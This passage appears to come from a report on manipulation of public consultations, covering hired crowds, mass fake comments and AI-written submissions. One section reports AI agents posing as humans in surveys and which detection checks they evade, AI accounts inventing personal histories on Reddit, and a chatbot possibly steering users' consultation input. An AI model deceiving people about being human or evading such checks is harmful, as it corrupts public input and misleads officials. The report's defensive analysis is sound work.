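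Leaving small groups to run themselves isn't a complete solution. Moderators in South Korea were supposed to do this, and many participants complained that there was too little time to talk. In an hour, nine or ten people get six or seven minutes each on average, and each group also had to use some of that time to agree on its questions for the experts.

Assigning facilitators to groups by lottery and changing them between sessions makes facilitation much easier to check. If one facilitator's groups keep dropping the same subject, the pattern will be visible. The organiser should also keep a public log of questions, recording when each arrived and when it was answered, and delay drafting until members have answers to the basic ones. A member who loses the chance to speak should be able to put the point in the log. This takes a few seconds, and it would have protected both the Belgian member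 and the moderator.

Outside observers are still needed, because a log records only what somebody chose to write down. The Commission allowed up to three observers in each working group, including researchers and campaigners. Both panels admitted two academics who later accused them of citizenwashing. Most of what outsiders know about the film, the interruption and the change of speakers comes from that access.

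## Hired, instructed and automated participants in open forums

Public hearings and online forums usually admit anyone who turns up. This suits people who care about a subject, but it also makes these events easy to pack. A firm needs only ten people to take ten of the 100 seats at an open hearing, whereas it might need 250,000 willing households to expect ten seats on a panel of 100 chosen by national lottery.

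An interested party can pack an open forum by telling its employees to attend, paying strangers to attend, or running false accounts online. Packing works best when turnout is low, because a few dozen people can then look like a large share of the public.

### Kyushu Electric's emails

On 26 June 2011, three months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese government held a televised hearing on restarting two reactors at Kyushu Electric Power's Genkai plant in Saga Prefecture. Viewers could send comments by email. Kyodo News' *Some 50 utility workers posed as citizens to back atomic power* (2011) reports that an executive vice president told staff to make the programme known. A lower-ranking employee then asked colleagues and affiliated companies to send supportive comments as ordinary citizens.

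Early reports put the number of people involved at about 50. Within days the company's own inquiry had raised it to 141, according to Asahi Shimbun's *141 Kyushu Electric employees sent pro-nuclear mail*. Fewer than one in 20 of the 2,900 people the company had asked complied, but the programme received only 286 messages in favour of nuclear power and 163 against. If the 286 included all 141 staged messages, the remaining messages were 145 in favour and 163 against, a majority against nuclear power. Some of the 141 no doubt believed what they wrote, but they could have said the same thing and named their employer.

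The company's Saga office also supplied sample messages and asked employees of its subsidiaries and partner companies to attend a residents' meeting on 8 July. Sixty-three of these employees attended, making up about 20% of the audience. A contractor who depends on a utility for work may find such a request hard to refuse.

An in-house whistle-blower exposed the emails. On 4 July a manager had denied their existence to a committee of the assembly in Kagoshima, another prefecture the company supplies, but two days later the company admitted the scheme. An outside panel later found, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Panel*, that the company's report to the ministry had omitted a meeting five days before the broadcast, at which Saga's governor, Yasushi Furukawa, told executives that people needed to hear voices in favour of the restart. Mainichi Daily News' *Kyushu Electric Power destroyed documents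 on pluthermal plant proposal, panel claims* (2011) reports the panel's further finding that a senior manager had ordered documents destroyed.

The panel concluded in September that Governor Furukawa had told the company to send supportive emails, though not to disguise them as messages from the public (Fackler, 2011, *Japan Official Ordered Nuclear E-Mails, Inquiry Finds*). He said the company had misunderstood. But the prefecture later indicated that it had known about similar conduct at a forum it sponsored in 2005 (The Japan Times, 2011, *Saga nuke scandal takes new turn*).

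Two other utilities said that the national nuclear regulator had asked them to find supporters for forums in 2006 and 2007. Boyd writes in *Japanese Nuclear Agency and Utilities Tried to Manipulate Public Opinion* that one of them, Chubu Electric, refused to arrange questions in advance but did invite its own staff so that fewer seats would be left for possible opponents. A confidential declaration to the sponsor gives no protection when the sponsor itself wants a supportive audience, so declarations about who sent a speaker have to be public.

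### Paid supporters in New Orleans

Entergy New Orleans, the city's monopoly electricity supplier, needed the city council's approval for a $210 million gas power plant. At hearings in October 2017 and February 2018, many supporters wore matching orange T-shirts. Dozens of them had received $60 to attend or $200 to deliver a prewritten speech, according to The Lens' *Documents show Entergy, PR firm knew more about astroturfing campaign*. This was astroturfing, which means presenting a paid or centrally organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion.

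Entergy hired a public relations firm, the Hawthorn Group, which hired Crowds on Demand, a company that supplies people for protests and meetings. Entergy ordered 75 supporters for the October hearing, including ten speakers. It spent about $55,000 on the two hearings. At the February hearing, the room filled early and guards kept out residents who had come to object.

The scheme began to come to light when Danil Faust, a former candidate for the state legislature, recognised a friend in an orange shirt. The friend put a finger to his lips, and later told Faust about the payment. Faust posted about it online, and The Lens, a local news outlet, found two more people who described being recruited and paid. The local television station WGNO noted that the hired speakers kept using the same phrases, among them "brain-eating amoeba". When several supposedly unconnected residents repeat a phrase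 that unusual at a power plant hearing, officials have reason to ask questions.

Entergy held an internal investigation and denied paying anyone, authorising payment or knowing about it. It said Hawthorn had brought in Crowds on Demand without permission and in breach of contract. Investigators appointed by the council concluded that Entergy executives "knew or should have known", according to The Lens' *Entergy investigators*. They quoted a text message from the chief executive, Charles Rice: "If Hawthorn can get more people I will pay". According to ThinkProgress' *City council fines Entergy New Orleans $5 million for using paid actors*, Entergy objected that the investigators' report left out evidence in its favour.

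Rice's message proves that Rice ordered a crowd of a specific size, but not that Rice knew each member would get cash. Hawthorn had told Entergy that the people would be "real supporters", and the documents Entergy first released contain no direct correspondence between Entergy executives and Crowds on Demand. However, Entergy's communications manager received three separate allegations of payment and, as far as the documents show, never asked Hawthorn whether they were true. Entergy also withheld evidence from the investigators. The claim that Entergy should have known about the payments is therefore well supported, but it is less certain that Entergy did know.

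New Orleans City Council's *Council Announces $5M Fine and Penalty Procedure for Entergy* (2018) describes the fine as the largest the council had ever imposed. Bloomberg Law's *Entergy New Orleans Fined $5 Million in Paid Actors Scandal* (2018) reports that Entergy also had to pay for the investigation and train its executives in ethics, and could not charge customers for the fine or the investigation. The fine was about 90 times what the two crowds had cost. But The Lens put Entergy's guaranteed profit on the plant, which opened in 2020, at about $23 million, more than four times the fine.

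Nobody can show that the crowds changed the vote. The council approved the plant 6–1, after expert testimony and a week-long evidentiary hearing. The harm to the residents left outside is easier to show, because they lost their chance to speak regardless of what the council would have decided.

Hearings on data centres are open to the same scheme, because there too a local council decides on a large private investment while neighbours worry about bills, water and noise. But a council may find it harder to respond. New Orleans regulates Entergy, and its investigators could demand documents, whereas a county usually has little power over a data centre developer once it has granted a permit. To compensate, it could require applicants to declare any paid or instructed supporters, and reserve the right to reopen a permit if the declaration proves false.

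### Committed opponents in the GM Nation debate

An open forum can be unrepresentative even if nobody pays or instructs the participants. In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored GM Nation, a six-week public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. The debate's official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, report in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005) that some 20,000 people attended open meetings and that organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. The organisers also recruited 77 people to ten closed discussion groups for comparison. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members read about the subject in between.

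Just over half of those in the open debate wanted no GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, according to The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. The recruited groups preferred delay to a permanent ban, had more doubts and saw more possible benefits. A survey of the general public, which the evaluators commissioned straight after the debate, found 36% opposed to GM food, 13% in favour and about two in five neither, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

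Committed opponents therefore dominated the open debate, much as supporters had dominated the October hearing in New Orleans, but they hid nothing. The evaluators describe self-selection, not an organised attempt to pack the meetings. *Conduct of the GM public debate*, a House of Commons committee report, similarly found that the process had failed to engage people beyond a self-selecting group who already had opinions. If ministers had treated the questionnaires as a referendum, they would have mistaken the views of this group for those of the public, much as a council would if it measured public support by counting T-shirts at a hearing.

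The recruited groups were an imperfect comparison because they had only 77 members and the organisers had excluded anyone with significant knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it, which was bound to make the groups look less decided than the public. Members also became more worried about the risks during their two weeks of reading, although more convinced of some medical benefits. In the evaluators' survey, 85% thought that too little was known about long-term effects on health. The open meetings exaggerated the strength of the opposition but correctly showed that most people were uneasy.

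### When a platform writes to its users

Online companies can fill a forum without hiring anyone, because they can contact millions of customers directly. Taiwan's vTaiwan process, an open consultation on digital laws, encountered this tactic early on. It uses Polis, software that lets people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's, and groups participants who voted alike. Liz Barry's *vTaiwan* (2016) explains that the organisers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and stakeholder networks, and that votes could be anonymous or linked to social media accounts.

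When vTaiwan discussed home rentals, Airbnb emailed all its members in Taiwan and asked them to show their support on the platform, according to Tang, who helped to build vTaiwan. Tang says that, contrary to what the company wanted, people who had used Airbnb split into three groups that all favored rules. One group wanted Airbnb to obey certain existing laws, another wanted duties for landlords, and the third wanted guarantees of quality and a ban on hotels posing as private homes. Only a minority wanted the government to stay out. Tang has a strong incentive to present vTaiwan favorably and gives no figures, but the account is plausible, since customers may not share a company's views on regulation.

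Grouping voters also offers some protection against sheer numbers. vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the notice for a poll on the ride-hailing company Uber, told participants that the system was not meant to count heads and that many people with the same view would appear as a single point. Numbers still matter, however. Suppose 600 participants form two groups, and 80% of each supports a licensing rule. A company then sends in 300 users who all reject the rule and form a third group. The rule still has 480 supporters out of 900, or 53%, but it no longer has support in every group. If the organiser recognises only proposals that all groups accept, the company can now veto proposals.

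An open appeal to customers is advocacy. Uber made one during a later Taiwanese consultation on rental car rules, arguing on its website that the changes would devastate its partners' livelihoods. Such appeals can backfire. In March 2024, TikTok used a message in its app to urge American users to call Congress about a bill that could ban it. The calls swamped congressional offices, and a House committee voted 50 to 0 to approve the bill the same day.

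A company's appeal to its users becomes manipulation if the company conceals the appeal or votes in users' names. AI developers need particular scrutiny because, during an ordinary conversation, a chatbot could encourage users to join a consultation on AI and suggest what to write, which users might mistake for neutral help. An organiser can ask every participant how they heard about the forum, and ask companies to publish the text of any appeal they send.

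### AI systems as respondents and discussants

False accounts used to need people to write for them. Westwood's 2025 paper *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* described an AI agent that could complete surveys with coherent, plausible answers. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the agent passed nearly all the usual checks and could change a survey's results.

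In January and February 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine agent set-ups each take a survey about AI 40 times (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). They told each agent to play a person of a given age and sex and to identify as human. The table averages the results of all 360 runs.

| Check | AI runs caught |
|---|---|
| A tick box that people cannot see | 59% |
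| The most effective of several instructions hidden in the page | 56% |
| reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor seems | 34% |
| A log of attempts to paste text | 22% |
| A picture that resembles a famous optical illusion but isn't one | 14% |
| A question asking whether the respondent used AI | 6% |
| Cloudflare, which looks for automated traffic | 0% |

No single check caught every set-up, but the hidden instruction, reCAPTCHA and the paste log together would have caught all 360 runs, because each set-up failed at least one of the three every time. This is encouraging, though the agents were not trained to beat the checks, and some ran on models that were already old.

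The same combination would also catch honest people. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), 45% of paid participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have been using AI, but people answering a public consultation often draft in a word processor first. Screen readers may also read hidden text aloud to blind users. A failed check should therefore lead to a follow-up question rather than automatic deletion.

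The agents differed from humans much more in their written answers than in their timing or ratings, so the text was the best clue. Because this is a difference between averages, it is more useful for noticing a contaminated batch than for identifying one respondent as an AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that suspected AI answers were longer and more detailed. Length and detail are a poor basis for screening consultation responses, because the most thorough one may come from a retired engineer with time to spare.

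Cost is no longer much of a barrier. Rilla and colleagues paid at most $1.81 for each completed survey, and as little as the cost of electricity. One commercial model in the experiment cost four cents per survey. At that price, 10,000 responses would cost $400, the same amount that two speakers in New Orleans received between them.

#### How common is it?

AI agents still seem to be rare in paid surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon of the survey company Prolific. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers as probably not human, but 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The study's detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people.

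Because these tests are small, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 2.4% even with no errors in 124 human surveys. That is more than the share flagged at most suppliers. Gordon thought the flagged responses probably came from crude older bots. Prolific also funded the study, and Westwood objected that nobody outside the company could examine the detector.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have declared ties to Prolific, argue that Westwood overstates the danger. Rilla and colleagues, who have no such ties, also think AI agents are rare on most of these platforms. They cite Gordon's study and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*.

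This offers little reassurance to organisers of open consultations on AI. Someone who cheats on a paid survey earns a small fee, whereas a company or campaign that floods a consultation may affect a rule worth millions. Paid panels can also suspend accounts, and some check identity documents, while a typical consultation page asks only for an email address.

AI systems can also pass as people in conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people hold five-minute text conversations with a human and an AI system at the same time, then say which was which. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played a persona, the participants chose it as the human 73% of the time. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts for months on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Some of the accounts invented painful personal histories. The moderators found out only when the researchers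 told them, and made the experiment public in April 2025.

These results are a strong argument against using anonymous text chat for deliberations whose outcome matters. *Public opinion trends in American society* points out that AI is a much greater threat where respondents can opt in than where researchers choose them in advance, and that the threat almost disappears in face-to-face interviews. Random invitation and in-person meetings, which organisers adopted for other reasons, are also among the best defences against automated participants.

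### Declarations, seats and comparison samples

Identity checks stop false accounts, and Rilla and colleagues recommend stronger checks for survey platforms. But the checks don't stop people who were hired or instructed to take part. The 63 Kyushu affiliates and the people in orange shirts were all real, and most could have shown valid identification.

To identify hired or instructed participants, an organiser needs to ask about money and instructions. Everyone who registers to speak could fill in a card stating who employs them, whether anyone is paying them to attend, and whether anyone asked them to come or gave them a text. The chair can read out the answers before each speech. People are entitled to come at a union's request or take a free bus from a campaign group, so a "yes" should not disqualify anyone, but it helps listeners judge how much weight to give the size of a crowd. A planted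 speaker may lie on the card, as a planted member of a randomly selected panel may, but a written lie is easier to punish than a vague reply to a reporter.

The company that stands to benefit should also sign a disclosure. In New Orleans, Entergy blamed its contractor, Hawthorn, which said it had never authorised payments to supporters. A permit applicant could have to list everyone it paid, transported or instructed, including through contractors and subcontractors, and accept responsibility for omissions. Entergy now bars its suppliers from paying supporters to attend or speak at meetings of bodies that oversee it. That rule is sensible, but it would not cover an employer that sends its own staff.

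Seating rules can limit how many residents are displaced by hired supporters, at almost no cost. Suppose a hall has 200 seats, and 75 hired supporters arrive before 300 residents. If seating is first come, first served, the supporters get 75 seats, or 38% of the hall. If everyone registers and the organiser allocates seats by lottery, the supporters get 40 seats on average, or 20%. Reserving most seats for people who live nearby would reduce the supporters' share further, and a video link with speaking rights would let people left outside take part.

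The online equivalent is a limit of one account per verified person. Limits based on internet addresses are cruder, because everyone in a household, library or office may share an address.

The most useful safeguard is to put the same questions to a separate random sample. GM Nation's evaluators did this by putting the debate's attitude questions to a representative sample. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would easily reveal a gap like the one in 2003. The comparison cannot show whether a company, a campaign or ordinary enthusiasm skewed the turnout. But it stops anyone from presenting the participants' views as the public's, and the sponsor can order it without accusing anybody. The budget should include it from the start. GM Nation's budget had no money for a systematic evaluation, and the evaluators worked without payment from the sponsor.

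### People who need to stay anonymous

Every check on identity also deters people with good reasons to hide their names. An employee who thinks an AI company is concealing a fault may lose their job for saying so at a hearing. A migrant may want to object anonymously to a government's use of AI in visa decisions, and someone hiding from a violent partner cannot safely publish an address. Keystroke tracking, which *A Penny for Your Prompts* recommends for detecting AI answers, would also worry many of them.

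Insiders often expose manipulation. A whistle-blower inside Kyushu Electric exposed the emails, and the crucial witness in New Orleans had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Requiring everyone in a forum to give their name and employer publicly may keep out some hired supporters, but it may also silence insiders who could expose them.

Collecting identities on a large scale is risky. From 2007 South Korea required large websites to verify the identities of people who posted comments. In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of one internet company. The next year the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement, partly because there was little sign it had reduced illegal posts.

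An organiser can have participants' names checked without publishing them. An independent body would confirm that each participant is a real person who has not already registered, issue a single-use code, and delete the identity documents by a fixed date. The organiser would see only the code and the participant's answers about payment and employer. If naming the employer would identify the participant, the organiser would see a category such as "AI developer" instead. People who do not trust the independent body should still be able to submit evidence anonymously. The organiser can check their claims and exclude their submissions from any totals.

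## Mass and falsified comments in written consultations

The size of the room limits how many hired supporters can attend a public meeting, but a written consultation has no such limit. Anyone with a list of names and some software can file more comments than a public meeting could hear in a year. When this happens, officials would learn more by asking whether the people named on the comments exist and agreed to send them than by asking, as they tend to, whether AI wrote the comments.

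### Four kinds of comment

In a form-letter campaign, a group writes the text and real supporters add their names. For example, *Don't Roll Back Public Comments*, a Food & Water Watch web page, asks Americans to oppose a federal proposal on air permits. The group says the proposal would stop residents from commenting on some AI data centres. The page shows the group's name, the docket number and the full letter, so it deceives nobody. Such letters still take up staff time, and officials can mistake 10,000 copies of one argument for 10,000 people who each reached it independently.

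Real supporters also use AI to draft letters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, describes Objector, a British service that scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection and writes the letter. This helps people who can't afford a planning consultant or who find writing difficult. The harm comes when submissions are long or contain mistakes. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that an Irish appeals body now takes appeals only through its website or by post, after receiving long AI-written submissions, some of them inaccurate or irrelevant. One official feared missing the real point of an appeal among the padding. The office has no evidence of automated appeals, so its problem is workload. Its web form has a word limit,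 which helps with long submissions whether or not AI wrote them.

Filing a comment under a real person's name without consent is far more serious. It misleads the official and harms the person named, whose neighbours or employer may read an opinion that person doesn't hold. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to constituents who had apparently emailed them in support of a gas pipeline, and learned that these people had sent no such emails. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, a report by Steven Balla and colleagues summarised by The Living Library, calls such comments "malattributed".

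Comments from invented people inflate the count without representing anyone's opinion. They can also go unnoticed for longer than comments that impersonate real people, because there is no victim to complain.

### Eighteen million fakes

In the best-documented case, fake comments were submitted under both invented names and real people's names used without their consent. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery, and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General, Letitia James, investigated for several years and concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported. The Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026), a staff analysis of another California bill, gives a breakdown of the fake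 comments.

| Who filed the fake comments | Position on repeal | Number | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors for a broadband industry campaign | For | 8.5 million | Real people who had not agreed |
| A 19-year-old college student in California | Against | 7.7 million | Invented |
| An unknown party | Against | 1.6 million | Invented |

Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) also noted that fake comments appeared on both sides. Slightly more of them opposed repeal than supported it. Unlike the fakes opposing repeal, the industry's came from a paid campaign and used real people's identities.

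Broadband for America, an industry group, reportedly spent $4.2 million on the contractors (NYSSCPA, *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments*, 2021). That is about 49 cents per fake comment. The contractors included lead-generation firms, which collect people's contact details and sell them to advertisers. They were supposed to find people willing to put their names to a comment.

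BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* traces one chain of subcontractors to a small Californian advertising company, which BuzzFeed News had earlier identified as LCX Digital. The company claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment. It had actually copied about 1.4 million of the names from records that hackers had stolen and put online in 2016, and taken most of the rest from an earlier FCC campaign. Investigators found that it had also fabricated all or nearly all of its records of consent in at least three other campaigns. A contractor's spreadsheet of consents therefore may not prove that people agreed to comment.

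In 2021, three contractors agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in total. They accounted for over 5.3 million of the comments, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). In 2023, three more, including LCX, agreed to pay $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). Good Jobs First's *Violation Tracker Individual Record* puts LCX's share at $400,000. Together, the settlements come to about 59 cents for each of the industry's fake comments. The broadband companies faced no penalty. The Attorney General found no evidence that they had direct knowledge of the fraud, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, and Law&Crime quotes the report as saying it had not found a violation of New York law. As with Entergy's hired crowd in New Orleans, several layers of contractors separated the client from the deception.

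Most of the fraud needed only a list of names and a few stock texts, but people still misdescribe the case. The legislator who introduced one of the California bills stated that all 22 million comments came from bots and passed as human because AI had written them so well. The committee's staff, however, wrote that researchers had traced over one million to language-generating bots.

Many of the fake comments used stock texts, so researchers could filter them out. In 2018 Ryan Singel of Stanford looked only at the roughly 800,000 comments with original wording and found that 99.7% opposed repeal. These comments did not represent public opinion, since people who write to a regulator in their own words usually feel strongly. But in 2017 original wording was fairly good evidence that a person had written the comment. AI can now give every letter in a campaign different wording, so the same method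 would accept well-made fakes while discarding form letters that real people chose to send.

### Five replies in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

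A Los Angeles Times investigation, which Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells advocacy campaign software it advertises as "AI-powered". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick and did not tell the newspaper who had paid. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, which opposed the rules.

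*Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, by Takemura, reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Clevinger had earlier said the campaign reached over half a million people. If so, about 4% of them sent a message, which is possible for a well-targeted campaign.

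District staff had reason to suspect the emails. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address under different names. The shared address alone does not establish that those emails were fake, because a platform might also use one address to send letters that real supporters had approved.

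The district then contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their comments and three said they knew nothing about them.

#### What three out of five can show

Three out of five is too little evidence to conclude that 60% of the 20,000 emails, or 12,000, were false. Even if the five had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true shares reasonably consistent with the result) would run from about 15% to 95%.

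The silence of the other 167 people makes matters worse. If all of them had sent their comments, only 3 of the 172 were false, or 2%. If none had, 170 were false, or 99%. The replies cannot narrow this range without an assumption about who answers such an email, and opposite assumptions are both believable:

- Suppose 10% of the 172 comments were false. Then three of about 17 victims replied, and two of about 155 genuine senders. People who discover that someone has used their name are angry, so they might well reply more often.
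- Suppose 90% were false. Then three of about 155 victims replied, and two of about 17 genuine senders. People tend to delete emails about a regulation they have never heard of, so this is plausible too.

If even one of the three denials is accurate, somebody sent a message without permission, which is a good reason to investigate. But the denials are almost no evidence of how often this happened. The district was right to call its check inconclusive. A coalition of Californian local governments was less careful, telling legislators that "many" people had disowned their messages and that a consultant had used AI to generate all 20,000.

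#### A better check

A sound way to check for falsified comments would start with a random sample of about 400, drawn separately from each submission route. Staff should not rely on the email address given, because whoever filed the comment chose it. They could instead find the named commenter through an independent source, such as the electoral roll where the law allows it, and then write, telephone and finally visit. If the commenter was invented, they would find no one of that name at the address.

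If staff ask "Did you send this?", someone who agreed to a campaign months ago but never saw the final text may say no. Staff could instead show the comment and offer several answers: "I wrote it", "I approved this text", "I agreed to support the campaign but did not see this text", "I never agreed", and "I can't remember". They should ask the same question of people whose comments they have already verified by other means, such as speakers who also handed in a written statement. If 5% of that group deny a comment they certainly sent, a similar share of the other denials may be due to forgetting.

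Suppose staff reach 300 of the 400, and 60 say they never agreed. The share of false comments in the sample is then between 15% (60 of 400), if everyone they missed was genuine, and 40% (160 of 400), if no one they missed was. Sampling error widens this to roughly 12% to 45%. This range is broad, but it rules out both an isolated mistake and a wholly fake campaign. Staff could narrow it by choosing 30 of the missing 100 at random and spending most of the remaining budget on finding them.

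An investigator with legal powers should also demand the platform's logs and compare them with what people in the sample say. Volunteers have built a simpler tool, Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, which lets residents search the district's comments for their own names. It is a good way to find victims but can't be used to estimate how common they are, because people who already suspect something are more likely to search.

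### Similar campaigns elsewhere

Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) announced a request for a criminal inquiry in February 2026. State lawmakers made a similar request in March, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported that month.

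The San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator had meanwhile received emails through another platform, Speak4, which also advertises AI features. The emails asked for more study of the economic effects of the regulator's rules, which CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign* (2026) describes as a familiar delaying tactic of the fossil fuel industry. Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had sent nothing. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid a software company that sent at least 85 letters. If the ten people are among those 85, at least 10 of the letters (about 12%) were false, a much firmer minimum than anyone has for Southern California.

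Green also found that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council did not say what the money was for. The Chronicle had reported the disowned emails before that quarter began, so the payment does not show that Chevron funded them. That spring, the regulator's staff recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. Officials in Ohio have received apparently fake comments opposing renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

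In Britain, a health consultation received false responses on a much larger scale. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a newspaper account of a University of Edinburgh study of a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping. The health department had classed 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes and gave the same answer about how they had heard of the consultation. Among the remaining responses, 79.6% supported the plans. If the department had counted every response, support would have appeared to be about 19%. Britain banned the sale of disposable vapes in June 2025. When exclusions change a result this much, a department should publish its rules for excluding responses and let outside researchers test them.

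California has since passed two laws on the subject. One of them, AB 1736, was signed on 13 July 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation 7.13.2026*, 2026). Lobbyists and lobbying firms were already banned from faking public support or using names without permission, and AB 1736 extends the ban to the organisations that hire them. But the underlying act does not apply to lobbying of local agencies, so the ban probably would not have covered lobbying of either air regulator.

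SB 1159, signed in September, bans knowingly using AI to make it falsely appear that a person has dealt with a government agency, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI, the ban would not apply to an identical campaign, even one that used people's names without their consent. A ban on false names, regardless of the tool used, would be simpler to enforce.

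### Who answers consultations on AI

Large consultations on AI have so far had a different problem, which is that some groups responded far more than others. Official accounts of the three consultations below do not describe falsified responses, but this is weak reassurance because nobody has published a check of a random sample of respondents to any of them.

In December 2024, the British government consulted on how copyright law should treat AI training. Its preferred option would have let developers train on published work unless the owner objected. The government received more than 11,500 responses. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case and 3% chose the government's option. Creative workers and their organisations had campaigned hard and openly, and on the final day of the consultation many newspapers carried the same protest on their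 front pages. The results are good evidence of what people who earn their living from copyright want, but they do not show what the public wants or that the government's option was a bad one.

In early 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan and received about 10,000 comments. Individuals sent most of them, and many objected to companies training AI on creative work without permission. OpenAI and Google wanted such training to be allowed, and also wanted federal law to override state rules on AI. The plan, published that July, did not mention copyright, but it told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money.

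The European Commission's 2020 consultation, held before it drafted the AI Act, drew a more even mix of respondents. Its 1,215 contributions came from 406 individual citizens (33%), 352 companies and business associations (29%), 160 civil society groups and unions (13%), 152 academic institutions (13%), 73 public authorities and 72 others. A large company can answer in its own name and again through several trade associations, so an auditor should ask how many separate positions the 352 business responses contained. The auditor should also ask who funded the civil society groups.

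### Do large numbers sway officials?

Agencies that write technical rules seem to give little weight to the number of comments they receive. Steven Balla and colleagues studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns directed at the US Environmental Protection Agency between 2012 and 2016, and found the agency less responsive to them than to detailed individual comments. In 2005 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar examined three federal regulations and found that agencies were more likely to adopt suggestions from sophisticated comments, which members of the public seldom wrote. The FCC also said that its net neutrality decision had not relied on comments without substance. The agency had an interest in saying so because its docket had been discredited, but the statement is consistent with the other findings.

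Neither study can fully separate the effect of the number of comments from the effect of what they request. Mass campaigns often ask for large changes, such as dropping a rule, while a detailed comment may ask for a new definition in one paragraph. Agencies would grant the smaller request more often even if they paid close attention to how many comments they received.

Elected officials have more reason to care how many people write to them, because the senders may also vote. In a 2020 experiment that the Brennan Center describes, researchers sent more than 7,000 American state legislators about 35,000 emails on policy issues, some written by AI and the rest by people. Legislators answered the AI-written emails almost as often as the others, with a gap of less than two percentage points. This suggests that their offices could not easily tell the difference, though a reply does not show that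 an email influenced a legislator's vote.

In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit, congressional staff said that individually written messages influence undecided members more than form emails do. AI may therefore increase a campaign's influence mainly by making centrally written letters look individual, since campaigns could already produce large numbers of messages at low cost in 2017.

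It is hard to tell whether the emails changed the vote of the South Coast board, which has both elected and appointed members. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". But Klink was advertising a service, and the insiders had worked on the rules that lost. Two of the seven opponents would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass. The opponents had also heard objections from almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The emails may have decided the vote, but the reprinted article's headline goes beyond the evidence in stating that AI-generated comments swayed the decision.

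### Checks before and after a comment arrives

In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued guidance on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The guidance recommends tools such as reCAPTCHA and duplicate detection, and asks agencies to be open about how they handle such comments, according to *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), an essay in The Regulatory Review by one of the Conference's attorneys. The guidance also suggests that agencies invite campaigns to file a single comment with many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*.

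That last idea saves staff time and is fair, because it still records how many people signed. ReCAPTCHA now looks less useful, because it caught only about a third of the AI runs in the 2026 survey experiment that tested it.

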